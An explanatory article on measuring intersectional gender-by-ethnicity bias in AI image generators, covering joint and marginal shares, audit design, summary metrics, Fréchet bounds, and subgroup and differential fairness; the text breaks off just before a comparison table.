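# Intersectional bias metrics for generative models: measuring gender bias within ethnic groups

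## Joint, marginal and conditional shares in generated output

A generative model is an AI system that produces new images or text in response to a prompt, usually a short written instruction. When the output shows or describes people, researchers can count how many are women or men, and how many are White, Black or Asian. Intersectional bias metrics count two or more of these attributes together. They exist because a model can produce as many women as men, and as many Black figures as White ones, even though four out of five of its Black figures are men.

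Here, an attribute is a demographic property, mainly gender, ethnicity or age, that someone reads from an output or names in a prompt. An ethnicity label is the ethnic or racial category that a classifier, name list or prompt assigns. A generated figure has no identity of its own, so the label describes how the figure looks or what its name suggests.

### Origin in discrimination law

The same problem arose in an earlier employment case, in which five Black women sued General Motors over a "last hired, first fired" layoff rule at its St. Louis plant. Before 1970 the plant employed some white women, who made seats and upholstery, but only one Black woman, a janitor. By late 1973 it had 155 Black women among roughly 8,500 employees, in a metropolitan area where Black women were nearly 22% of the population, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *DeGraffenreid v. General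 Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). In January 1974 the plant laid off workers hired after May 1968, including every Black woman in production.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri held that the women could sue for "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both." It rejected the sex claim partly because General Motors had hired women, and it dismissed the race claim after failing to merge it with another case. The appeals court upheld part of the outcome for other reasons and did not fully accept the district court's reasoning.

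In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) used the case as an example of what she called a "single-axis framework." Courts based their test for sex discrimination on the experience of white women and their test for race discrimination on that of Black men, so both tests could miss a harm that fell only on Black women. She also discussed *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, in which the court left the plaintiff with statistics on Black women alone. The court calculated that two more promotions would have brought their number to the expected level. With so few people, almost no pattern could count as proof. Audits of generated images have the same problem when a group rarely appears.

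Machine-learning researchers adopted this distinction. In *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, Gohar and Cheng (2023) contrast "independent" groups, such as women or Black people, with intersectional ones, such as Black women, and note that a system can be fair to independent groups but unfair to intersectional ones. Counting the combinations captures only part of Crenshaw's argument. She held that adding Black women to an existing analytical structure would not solve the problem, because the structure itself was based on other people's experience.

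### How an audit works

To audit a generator, researchers choose a prompt, sample many outputs, label each one, tabulate the labels, and compare the table with a reference distribution. For example, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) used four neutral prompts, which name no gender or ethnicity: "a human being," "a person," "an individual" and "someone," each followed by "photorealistic." The study ran each prompt 400 times on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and 400 times on OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, for a total of 3,200 images. The repetition matters because the same prompt gives a different picture on every run.

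The share of women can also differ widely between neutral prompts that look interchangeable. GPT Image 1.5 produced women in 0.8% of the images for "a human being" and in 72.5% of those for "someone." A share measured with one neutral prompt therefore applies only to that prompt, and an average over several prompts depends on which ones the auditor picked.

Balestri got the labels from DeepFace, a software library that guesses gender, race and age from a face. Such programs are called attribute classifiers. Other auditors use human annotators or ask a model questions about each image. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) found all of these methods among 36 papers, only six of which looked beyond two genders. Every method infers a category from appearance, and classifiers make more errors on some groups than on others. The 2018 *Gender Shades*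 audit found that commercial systems misread the gender of darker-skinned women more than 30% of the time but made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men.

The choice of what to pool can determine the result. Across all 3,200 images in the study, women made up 61.5%, a moderate skew, but no single generator had a share close to that. Gemini's share was 93.7% and GPT Image's was 29.4%.

The last step needs a reference distribution, the set of shares the auditor compares the output with. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* reports that 69% of the generated ophthalmologists were men, compared with 73% of ophthalmologists in the United States. The images therefore under-represent men by 4 percentage points relative to the workforce, but over-represent them by 19 points relative to equal shares. Training data can also serve as a reference.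 In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) found that 65% of the figures generated by Stable Diffusion XL were men, although a sample of its training images had equal numbers of men and women.

The arithmetic does not determine which reference is right. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) asked 719 Americans to choose among sets of ten generated people, such as CEOs or nurses, with zero to ten women in each set. On average, participants preferred proportions close to those they believed were real, though slightly nearer parity for CEOs, nurses and terrorists. These preferences are evidence about users' expectations, but as Richter, Krügel and Uhl note, they do not determine what is ethically appropriate.

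### Three kinds of share

Suppose an auditor enters a neutral prompt 1,000 times and the labels come out as follows.

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Black | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Each combination of attribute values, such as Black woman, is a cell. Three kinds of share come out of the table:

- The **marginal share** is the proportion of outputs with one attribute value, whatever the other attributes are. For women it is 500/1,000, or 0.5. For Black figures it is also 0.5.
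- The **joint share** is the proportion of all outputs that fall in one cell. For Black women it is 100/1,000, or 0.1.
- The **conditional share** is the proportion with one attribute value among outputs that have another. Women among Black figures are 100/500, or 0.2. Women among White figures are 400/500, or 0.8.

A joint share is a conditional share multiplied by a marginal one: P(woman and Black) = P(woman | Black) × P(Black) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The vertical bar reads "given." Adding up such products over every ethnicity e gives the overall share of women:

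P(woman) = Σₑ P(woman | e) × P(e) = (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.5

The surplus of women among White figures exactly offsets the shortage among Black figures, so the output as a whole is perfectly balanced by gender. It is also perfectly balanced by ethnicity. A single-attribute measure, meaning a bias score computed from the marginal shares of one attribute, therefore gives this generator the best possible result for both gender and ethnicity.

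Marginal shares constrain the cells very little. With both margins at 500, the number of Black women could be anything from 0 to 500. In general, the joint share of two attribute values a and b can lie anywhere between max(0, P(a) + P(b) − 1) and the smaller of P(a) and P(b). AlDahoul and colleagues generated 10,000 images from "a photo of a person" and give race and gender separately, with 35% women and 33% Black figures. Those shares are compatible with a set that contains no Black women and with one in which every Black figure is a woman. For this reason, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* that marginal statistics alone cannot characterize representational bias.

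Real output can show a milder form of the same cancellation. In *Unveiling Bias*, Cordero, Zhao and colleagues (2025) generated 2,800 images with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 from 28 prompts about occupations, activities and character traits, and one researcher labeled them by hand. Women made up 51.6% of the figures overall. They were 36% of White figures (466 women and 822 men) but the majority in every other group, and they outnumbered men by more than two to one among Asian and Latin figures. Since White figures were 47% of the images, the formula above gives a share of about 65% for women among everyone else.

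Some of that pattern comes from pooling the prompts. The images for "corrupt," "dishonest" and "unethical" people were mostly White and almost entirely male. Without those three prompts, women's share among White figures rises to roughly 45%, going by the published percentages, which narrows the gap between White figures and the rest but does not close it. An association in a pooled table may therefore partly reflect the mix of prompts, so an auditor who wants to measure associations within a prompt has to analyze each prompt separately.

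### Four summary numbers

A two-by-two table is easy to read, but comparing many models or prompts calls for a single number for each. Four such numbers are common, and they measure different things.

The simplest measure is the **difference in conditional shares**, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 here. Women's share is 60 percentage points higher among White figures than among Black figures. The sign shows the direction of the gap, and zero means women have the same share in both groups.

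The **odds ratio** compares odds instead of shares. Among White figures, the odds that a figure is a woman are 400 to 100, or 4. Among Black figures, they are 100 to 400, or 0.25. The odds ratio is 4 divided by 0.25, or 16, where 1 would mean no association. A small difference between shares near 0% or 100% can produce a large odds ratio. If women were 99% of one group and 96% of another, the difference in shares would be only 0.03, but the odds ratio would be about 4.

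**Mutual information** measures how much knowing one attribute reduces uncertainty about the other. It compares each joint share with the independence baseline, the share that would result if gender and ethnicity were unrelated, found by multiplying the two marginal shares:

I = Σ P(g, e) × log₂ [P(g, e) / (P(g) × P(e))]

Here g runs over genders and e over ethnicities, and the baseline for every cell is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two cells of 400 images contribute a total of 0.8 × log₂(0.4/0.25), about 0.54, and the two cells of 100 contribute 0.2 × log₂(0.1/0.25), about −0.26. The sum is about 0.28 bits. Learning the ethnicity label therefore reduces the uncertainty about a figure's gender from one bit, the same as a coin toss, to 0.72 bits. Mutual information is never negative and does not show the direction of the association, so swapping the White and Black rows would leave it unchanged.

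The **total variation distance from equal cells** is half the sum of the absolute gaps between each cell's share of the images and one quarter. Here it is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.3. This is the fraction of images that would have to change cells to make the four equal, or 300 out of 1,000.

The worked table is unusually symmetrical, which hides how far these numbers can part ways. Three other sets of 1,000 images bring it out.

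| White women / White men / Black women / Black men | Difference | Odds ratio | Mutual information (bits) | Distance from equal cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 / 100 / 100 / 400 | 0.6 | 16 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 720 / 180 / 20 / 80 | 0.6 | 16 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 450 / 450 / 50 / 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 450 / 50 / 450 / 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

In the set with 720 White women, the gender split within each group is the same as in the original table, but Black figures make up only a tenth of the output. The difference and the odds ratio stay the same because neither depends on group size. Mutual information drops by more than half because the ethnicity label is nearly always "White" and so carries less information. The distance from equal cells increases because the set contains almost no Black women.

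The last two rows have the same distance, 0.40, for unrelated reasons. One generator rarely produces Black figures but splits both ethnic groups evenly by gender. The other produces both ethnic groups equally often, but 90% of all its figures are women. All three measures of association are correctly at their neutral values for both generators, since the gender split within each generator is the same for both ethnic groups. A measure of association therefore cannot replace the marginal shares and must be reported with them.

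Empty cells also make some metrics undefined. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced no Black figures in Balestri's 1,600 images, so the share of women among its Black figures is zero divided by zero. The difference in that share and the odds ratio between White and Black figures are therefore undefined, though the distance from equal cells can still reflect the absence. A difference or an odds ratio also compares only two groups at a time, so researchers with more than two ethnicity labels must choose which pair to compare. Mutual information and total variation distance extend to any number of cells.

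### Ethnicity that appears and ethnicity that the prompt names

The prompts considered so far specify neither ethnicity nor gender. An auditor can instead specify the ethnicity in the prompt. Both approaches yield a "share of women among Black figures," and reports do not always make clear which approach produced it.

Under a neutral prompt, the gender-by-ethnicity table reflects both how often each ethnicity appears and how gender is split within it. Joint shares, mutual information and the distance from equal cells therefore depend on both. A conditional share adjusts for how often a group appears, but the number of images used to estimate it still depends on that frequency. GPT Image 1.5 produced 38 Black figures in 1,600 images, so any estimate of the gender split among them would have a large sampling error.

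With an identity prompt, one that names or signals a gender or ethnicity, the auditor fixes the size of each group in advance. *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes*, a 2023 analysis of the image generator Midjourney by the news outlet Rest of World, included 100 images for each of several nationalities. Of the images for "an Indian person," 99 appeared to show a man, while 94 of those for "an American person" showed a woman. Women make up about 47% of the two sets combined, which is close to parity but does not reflect the results for either prompt. The two prompts have equal weight in that figure because the journalists chose to include the same number of images for each. Calculating an overall share of women from such data requires a value for P(e) in the formula, whether from a census or from an assumption about what users ask for.

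The two procedures can also give different results for the same generator, because naming a group in the prompt changes more than how often that group appears. Nearly all of Midjourney's Indian figures looked over 60, and 92 of the 100 wore a turban or similar headwear. The prompt had produced a stock image of an elderly holy man, and the figures' gender was part of that image. Figures that a classifier labels Indian under the prompt "a person" might not follow the same pattern. Nationality is also an imperfect proxy for ethnicity, most obviously for Americans. An observed conditional share describes what users see when they do not specify a group, while a prompted share describes what they see when they do.

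Prompted audits need a reference distribution that is also conditional. *OASIS Uncovers (2025)* defines a stereotype score as a departure from P*(A | C), the true distribution of an attribute A given a concept C, such as a nationality, and uses census data for the reference where it can. Where no statistics exist, the reference and the resulting score depend on a convention. For mustaches among Mexicans, the paper multiplies the male share of the population by an assumed 50% chance that a man has one, to get about 0.255.

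### Who appears and how they appear

All of these shares measure who is in the output. Other measures cover how the output presents people, or how viewers and models rate them. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) measured both frequency and presentation in generated images. Women appeared less often than men for "competent person" and more often for "person" and "warm person." The images of women also had broader smiles, more tilted heads and less prominent faces than the images of men, differences that equal numbers would not have removed.

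For ratings, the cells hold averages instead of counts, and the intersectional question is whether the gap between ethnic groups differs by gender. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias (2026)* found that generated White faces scored higher on attractiveness than generated Black faces. On the MEBeauty scale, the gap was 0.86 for faces from prompts that specified men and 0.63 for those from prompts that specified women. The difference between those gaps, 0.23, is an interaction, which is the part of the result that adding the separate effects of gender and ethnicity does not explain. On the SCUT scale, the gaps were 0.65 and 0.58, and the interaction was 0.07. A set with 250 images in every cell would score perfectly on all four summary numbers above and could still contain gaps like these.

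## Audits that score each attribute separately

Many audits of image generators score gender, age and skin tone separately, without building a gender-by-ethnicity table, and some then average the scores. An early example is *DALL-Eval* (2022), a benchmark by Cho, Zala and Bansal. They combined 83 professions with "a man," "a woman" or "a person," generated nine images per prompt, and measured how far the gender and skin tone distributions each departed from equal shares.

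Four years later, this is still the usual approach. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues reviewed papers from 2022 to 2025 in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026). They don't count single-attribute audits, but they cite only two intersectional analyses among audits that label images automatically, and they describe such work as usually limited to gender and race. They also found that most studies name an ideal, such as equal shares, without stating how large a departure from it is acceptable.

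### EmergencyBias and its score

*EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven image models on scenes of a drowning, a fall on a subway platform, a fall in a city street, an apartment fire, a car accident and a flood. Each prompt describes the scene and instructs the model to show the visible reaction of a "nearby person." Neutral prompts don't specify the person's identity, while identity prompts add a word such as "female," "older" or "East Asian." Each model generated ten images for each of 60 prompts, for a total of 4,200 images. Another 1,050 images of matching scenes without an emergency served as a comparison.

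Tang and colleagues used the majority label from three multimodal language models to classify the person in crisis and the nearest bystander in each image by gender (male or female), age (young, middle-aged or older) and skin tone (light, medium or dark). Four people also labeled a random sample of 400 images. Tang and colleagues report average agreement of 88.2% on the bystander's behavior, such as posture or physical help, but give no agreement figure for the gender, age and skin-tone labels, on which the demographic score depends.

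That score, the Demographic Bias Score (DBS), is the average distance between each category's share and an equal share:

DBS = (1/n) × Σᵢ |pᵢ − 1/n|

Here n is the number of categories and pᵢ is the share of category i. Across all seven models, men made up 85.67% of the people in crisis under neutral prompts, which gives 100 × ½ × (0.3567 + 0.3567) = 35.67. Men made up 68.96% of the bystanders, which gives 18.96. Tang and colleagues average the two roles to get about 27.3 for gender, repeat the calculation for age and skin tone, and average the three results.

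They also computed the score for each model separately:

| Model | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 9.32 | 21.09 | 22.22 | 17.55 |
| Qwen-Image-2 | 28.95 | 21.05 | 21.05 | 23.68 |
| FLUX.2-pro | 30.00 | 21.11 | 22.22 | 24.44 |
| Seedream-5 | 20.00 | 25.56 | 27.78 | 24.44 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 28.33 | 23.33 | 22.22 | 24.63 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 44.64 | 37.55 | 27.78 | 36.66 |
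| Qwen-Image-2512 | 44.74 | 38.27 | 28.35 | 37.12 |
| Mean | 29.43 | 26.85 | 24.52 | 26.93 |

### What the averages hide

Seedream-5 and FLUX.2-pro have the same overall score, 24.44. Seedream-5 is more balanced by gender, while FLUX.2-pro is more balanced by age and skin tone, so a developer choosing between them would need the separate scores for each attribute.

The columns are also on different scales, because the highest possible DBS is 50 for an attribute with two categories and 44.4 for one with three. As a percentage of the maximum, the mean is 60% for age, 59% for gender and 55% for skin tone, so age scores slightly higher than gender. Tang and colleagues conclude from the unscaled means that gender shows the most bias.

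Even within one attribute, very different outputs can have the same score. Three of the seven models scored 22.22 for skin tone. A set of figures that is half light-skinned and half medium-skinned, with no dark-skinned figures, would get that score. So would a set that is two-thirds medium-skinned, one-sixth light-skinned and one-sixth dark-skinned.

The result also depends on whether the auditor averages separate scores or pools the images before scoring. Suppose a generator made every person in crisis a woman and every bystander a man. Each role would score 50, and so would their average, the same as for a generator that drew only men. Pooling the two roles before scoring would give 0. The published results show this effect to a lesser degree. When Tang and colleagues pooled the images from all seven models, the overall score was 22.13, below the mean of 26.93. The age score fell the most,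 from 26.85 to 18.46, which suggests that the models skew toward different age groups and partly offset one another.

None of these scores combines attributes. Women were 31.04% of the bystanders and dark-skinned people 6.33%, but the study does not report how many bystanders were dark-skinned women. Every labeled figure has both a gender and a skin-tone label, so the researchers could have counted these women without further labeling.

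### Occupations and labor data

Equal shares are a questionable benchmark for jobs whose actual workforces are far from balanced. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared generated workers with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They tested four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image generators, on 20 occupations. For each occupation, they wrote five neutral prompts and generated 20 images per prompt with each version. They used DeepFace to label the resulting 8,000 images.

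Men made up 76.4% of the generated figures. Across occupations, women's share of the figures was on average 20.4 percentage points below their share of the workforce in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 31.2 points below it in the older SDXL. In historically female occupations, the gap in SDXL was 45.9 points. Women are 48% of US scientists but made up between 1% and 18% of the generated scientists, depending on the model version.

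A labor-force share can itself be an average of dissimilar groups. The reference share of women for "cleaner" is 46%, which combines janitors (about 29% women) with housekeeping cleaners (about 89% women). The models produced 8% to 20% women, so they underrepresent women compared with either job, but the size of the gap depends on which job "cleaner" refers to.

Gupta and Brown also report that 59.1% of the figures were White and 9.7% were Black. They do not break these percentages down by gender, and they leave a full analysis of race to later work.

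### BiasIG

A benchmark can cover several attributes without measuring their combinations. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, wrote 47,040 prompts to test what they call multi-dimensional social biases by sex, race and age. For neutral prompts, their score compares the generated shares p of one attribute with reference shares q:

S = ½ × [p·q / (‖p‖ × ‖q‖) + 1]

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two lists of shares, which is 1 when the lists are identical. Luo and colleagues then take a weighted average over attributes and prompts. The calculation uses no joint shares, so BiasIG's main score combines separate attribute scores and does not include a score for each combination of attributes.

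The formula also gives high scores to heavily skewed output. Shares are never negative, so the cosine cannot fall below 0 and S cannot fall below 0.5. Against a reference of half women and half men, a generator that draws only men has a cosine of 0.71 and scores 0.85. The eight models' overall scores, which ranged from 82.35 to 89.32 out of 100, are therefore compatible with a severe skew in one attribute.

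BiasIG includes one intersectional example outside its main score. For the prompt "tennis player," SDXL Turbo produced 50.94% women. When the prompt also specified an ethnicity, the share of women was 56.28% for White players, 40.00% for Black, 35.31% for East Asian and 21.88% for South Asian. Luo and colleagues describe only the South Asian result as severely skewed and the others as balanced, although the East Asian share is about 15 percentage points below half. These shares are conditional on the ethnicity in the prompt, and the differences between them could not be inferred from the nearly even split under the neutral prompt.

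### What marginal shares leave undetermined

The previous section gave limits on a joint share without proving them. Statisticians call them the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The upper limit holds because the figures with both values are a subset of those with A and of those with B. The lower limit holds because the share of figures with at least one of the two values, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), cannot exceed 1, so P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. P(A and B) also cannot be negative.

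Both limits can be reached. If all the figures stand in a row with the A figures filling the left end, the overlap is largest when the B figures also start from the left and smallest when they start from the right.

Now take 1,000 figures, of whom 40% are women and 10% are Black. The joint share of Black women lies between max(0, 0.4 + 0.1 − 1) = 0 and min(0.4, 0.1) = 0.1. Dividing by the 10% who are Black gives women's share among Black figures, which can be anything from 0% to 100%. Three generators with these marginal shares could look like this:

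| | Black women | Black men | Other women | Other men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Black women | 0 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Gender unrelated to ethnicity | 40 | 60 | 360 | 540 |
| No Black men | 100 | 0 | 300 | 600 |

Any score computed from the marginal shares alone is the same for all three. More generally, if an ethnic group is no larger than the smaller of the two genders, the marginal shares are compatible with any gender split within that group. Most minority groups in generated images meet that condition.

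*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) describes the same problem by counting equations. A two-by-two table has four unknown cells, but its margins supply only three independent constraints. This gap grows with the number of categories. EmergencyBias has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations of gender, age and skin tone, but its marginal shares supply only six independent constraints, including the requirement that the cells add up to 1, which leaves twelve degrees of freedom.

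An auditor who knows only the marginals can still publish the range of values the fairness metric could take. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) proposes finding the joint distributions that fit the known marginals, computing the metric for each, and reporting the minimum, maximum and average. The minimum and maximum follow from the data, but the average also depends on which of the possible distributions the search includes and how it weights them.

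The bounds are useful for the largest group in Gupta and Brown's results but not for a small one. Women were 23.6% of the images and White figures 59.1%, so women could have been at most 40% of the White figures. For the Black figures, the range is again 0% to 100%, which means there could have been anywhere from no Black women to 776.

When the marginal shares are close to 100%, the bounds become tight. Luo and colleagues say that models overwhelmingly generate young White women for "an attractive person," although they list the shares of women, White figures and young figures separately. With three attribute values, the lower limit is the sum of the three shares minus 2. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this is 0.8969 + 0.7875 + 0.9906 − 2, so at least 67.5% of its figures were young White women. The minimum is above 62% for all five models in their example. The marginals alone are enough to support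 their claim, but they don't determine the gender split among the few non-White figures.

### When marginal fairness is enough

*Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022) gives conditions under which separate scores for each attribute limit the differences between subgroups. The paper studies classifiers, which assign each person an outcome. In a generated emergency scene, the outcome could be whether the bystander helps.

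An attribute's marginal unfairness is the largest absolute log ratio of outcome rates between any two of its groups. Intersectional unfairness is the same quantity for groups that combine attributes, such as dark-skinned women. It is provably at most the sum of the marginal unfairness values if the attributes are independent both in the whole population and among people with the same outcome.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. For an outcome y and attribute values a and b,

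P(y | a, b) = P(y) × P(a, b | y) / P(a, b)

The two conditions allow both joint probabilities on the right to be split into products, which gives

P(y | a, b) = P(y) × [P(y | a) / P(y)] × [P(y | b) / P(y)]

The ratio between two subgroups is then the product of the single-attribute ratios, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. In EmergencyBias, under identity prompts, male bystanders helped 61.50% of the time and female bystanders 55.64%, a ratio of 1.11. Dark-skinned bystanders helped 66.85% of the time and medium-skinned bystanders 62.30%, a ratio of 1.07. If both conditions held, dark-skinned men would help about 1.19 times as often as medium-skinned women, the largest ratio between any two subgroups.

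The result fails without the second condition. Molina and Loiseau give a counterexample that applies to four groups of equal size. If White women and Black men help 75% of the time, and White men and Black women help 25% of the time, then women, men, White figures and Black figures each help 50% of the time. Both marginal scores are zero, yet some subgroups help three times as often as others. Gender and ethnicity are independent among all the bystanders but not among those who help, three-quarters of whom are White women or Black men.

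Molina and Loiseau consider the two conditions too strong to expect in practice. They also prove a looser bound that adds a penalty for dependence between the attributes and allows a chosen fraction of comparisons to exceed it. In tests on 1990 US census data, the sum of the marginal scores was a reasonable approximation, but they call the bounds "not very effective." Auditors of image models also cannot assume that gender is independent of ethnicity in the output, because that is what an intersectional audit is meant to measure.

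### The case for single-attribute measures

A generator that misses its target for gender alone must also miss the target for at least one combination of gender and ethnicity, because if every combination had its target share, the overall gender shares would be on target too. Single-attribute scores are therefore a quick first test, but a debiasing method that fixes only gender can pass it and still leave the combinations uneven. The scores are also easy to understand: "48% of scientists are women, but at most 18% of the generated ones are."

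Reference data are also easier to find for single attributes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics table that Gupta and Brown used gives the percentage of women and the percentage of Black workers in each occupation, but not the percentage of Black women.

The strongest practical argument for scoring each attribute separately is sample size. With 100 images per occupation and model, Gupta and Brown's margin of error for women's share is about 10 percentage points either way. Black figures make up 9.7% of the full set. At that rate, about ten of those 100 figures would be Black, and the margin for women's share among them would be about 31 points. Matching the original precision would take roughly 1,030 images per occupation and model, or more than 82,000 in total instead of 8,000. The argument is weaker for the full set, which contains about 776 Black figures, enough to estimate women's share among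 them to within roughly 4 points, though that estimate would mix 20 occupations and four models.

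## Subgroup fairness and differential fairness

Auditors who score combinations of attributes have to decide how much a small group should count. Subgroup fairness weights each group by its size, while differential fairness weights all groups equally. Both definitions date from 2018 and were designed for classifiers, such as a program that approves or rejects loan applications, but they also work for generated images.

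### Subgroup fairness

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) begin *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* with a population in which race and gender are independent and evenly split. A classifier approves every Black man and every White woman and rejects every Black woman and every White man. As in the counterexample by Molina and Loiseau, the approval rate is 50% for each race and each gender. They call this "fairness gerrymandering," and in their experiments ordinary learning methods produced similar violations on real data without anyone intending it.

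No one can demand equal treatment for every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a collection of groups in advance, such as all combinations of race and gender, and require that every group g in it satisfy

P(g) × |P(approved) − P(approved | g)| ≤ γ

The left side is the group's size-weighted deviation, which is its share of the population, P(g), times the distance between its approval rate and the overall rate. The tolerance is γ. In the example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 0.5 below the overall rate, so their size-weighted deviation is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

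The overall rate includes the group itself, so the group's deviation from it equals 1 − P(g) times the gap between the group and everyone else. Weighting that deviation by P(g) gives P(g) × (1 − P(g)) × gap, which cannot exceed 0.25. A tolerance of 0.05 is therefore a fifth of the maximum.

The weight limits the effect of sampling error in small groups. An estimated approval rate for a group of five people may be far off, but multiplying by the group's tiny share shrinks the error. Kearns and colleagues prove that an auditor can accurately estimate the weighted deviation for all the groups at once if the sample is large enough and the collection of groups is not too complex. They also define a version for false-positive rates, but it requires a correct answer for each person, and a generated figure has no correct gender.

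### Why the worst group is hard to find

With d yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^d groups that combine some of them, or about a million groups for 20 attributes and a trillion for 40. The amount of data needed grows only in proportion to d, so the main obstacle is computation.

Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a group that violates the definition is equivalent to a problem called weak agnostic learning. In that problem, a program receives labeled examples and a fixed class of prediction rules. If some rule in the class predicts the labels better than a coin toss, the program must find one that also beats a coin toss, though perhaps by a smaller margin. "Agnostic" means that no rule has to predict every label correctly.

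An audit becomes this problem if we treat the classifier's decisions as the labels and group membership as the prediction. In the example, the rule "rejected if a Black woman, otherwise approved" is right about everyone except White men, or 75% of the time. In general, when a classifier approves half of the population, a group with a weighted deviation of v gives a rule that is right with probability ½ + 2v, which here is ½ + 2 × 0.125 = 0.75. Conversely, a rule that is right more than half the time identifies a group whose approval rate differs from the overall rate.

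Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method always solves weak agnostic learning, even when each rule is a simple conjunction such as "Black and female and over 60." Therefore, no efficient method always solves auditing either. But this is a worst-case result, and common learning methods often find good rules in practice. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression this way to audit and train classifiers on a dataset with 18 protected attributes.

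Most image audits cover far too few groups for the difficulty of this search to matter. EmergencyBias has 18 combinations of gender, age and skin tone, or 47 groups if a group can also be defined by only one or two of these attributes, and an auditor can check them all in a spreadsheet. The search becomes relevant for larger collections of groups, as in multi-group proportional representation, a worst-group metric for images.

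### Differential fairness and the 80% rule

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, compare the cells with one another and use ratios. A classifier is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every pair of cells sᵢ and sⱼ that occur in the population,

exp(−ε) ≤ P(y | sᵢ) / P(y | sⱼ) ≤ exp(ε)

The smallest ε that satisfies this is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio. It is 0 if all cells have the same rates and ln 2 (about 0.69) if one cell gets some outcome twice as often as another. The formula comes from differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Similarly, a small ε means someone who learns only the outcome can infer little about the person's race and gender.

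Foulds and colleagues present differential fairness as an extension of the 80% rule in the US government's 1978 guidelines on hiring. Under that rule, there is evidence of adverse impact if a disadvantaged group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. The threshold corresponds to ε = −ln 0.8, about 0.223.

However, the rule applies only to the favorable outcome, whereas differential fairness covers every outcome. If an employer hires 95% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of hiring rates is 0.95, which passes the rule easily. But the rejection rates are 5% and 10%, so ε is 0.69. Differential fairness makes more sense for generated figures, since neither "woman" nor "man" is the favorable outcome.

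The rule's legal standing is now uncertain. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has moved to rescind the guidelines. According to a National Law Review article published before any final rule, the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The rescission would not bind other agencies that use the guidelines. Whether or not the guidelines are rescinded, the use of 0.223 as a benchmark for ε is a convention.

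### From cells to single attributes

A guarantee on the cells automatically covers each attribute alone. The rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for women of each ethnicity e:

P(y | woman) = Σₑ P(y | woman, e) × P(e | woman)

The overall rates for women and men are averages of the cell rates, so they must lie within the range of those rates, and their ratio cannot exceed the largest ratio between cells.

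Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with invented university admissions, adapted from a medical dataset:

| | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 88.2% |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 72.0% |
| Both races | 78.0% | 82.6% | |

Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race but the lower rate overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Even so, ε is 0.23 for gender and 0.87 for race, both below the 1.51 for the four combinations of gender and race. Under the 80% rule, the university passes on gender, where the ratio of admission rates is 0.94, and on race, where it is 0.82. It fails when the lowest of the four combinations is compared with the highest, where the ratio is 0.74.

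Subgroup fairness lacks this property because splitting a group also splits its weight. On data from COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, Foulds and colleagues found a worst weighted deviation of 0.066 for gender alone but 0.060 for the combinations of race and gender. An auditor who uses subgroup fairness must therefore also include women, men and each race as separate groups.

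### Both measures on generated images

When the definitions are applied to a generator, the outcome can be "depicted as a woman" and the groups can be the ethnicity labels. In the table from the first section, women are 80% of the White figures and 20% of the Black figures. The largest ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so ε = ln 4, about 1.39. Black figures are half of the output, and the share of women among them is 0.3 below the overall share of 0.5, so the size-weighted deviation is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

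Multiplying out the size-weighted deviation gives it a simple meaning:

P(e) × |P(woman) − P(woman | e)| = |P(woman) × P(e) − P(woman and e)|

The measure is the difference between a cell's joint share and its independence baseline. For Black women, the baseline is 0.25 and the joint share is 0.10, so the generator produced 150 fewer Black women per 1,000 images than it would have if gender and ethnicity were unrelated.

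The two measures can differ greatly, as these sets of 1,000 images show:

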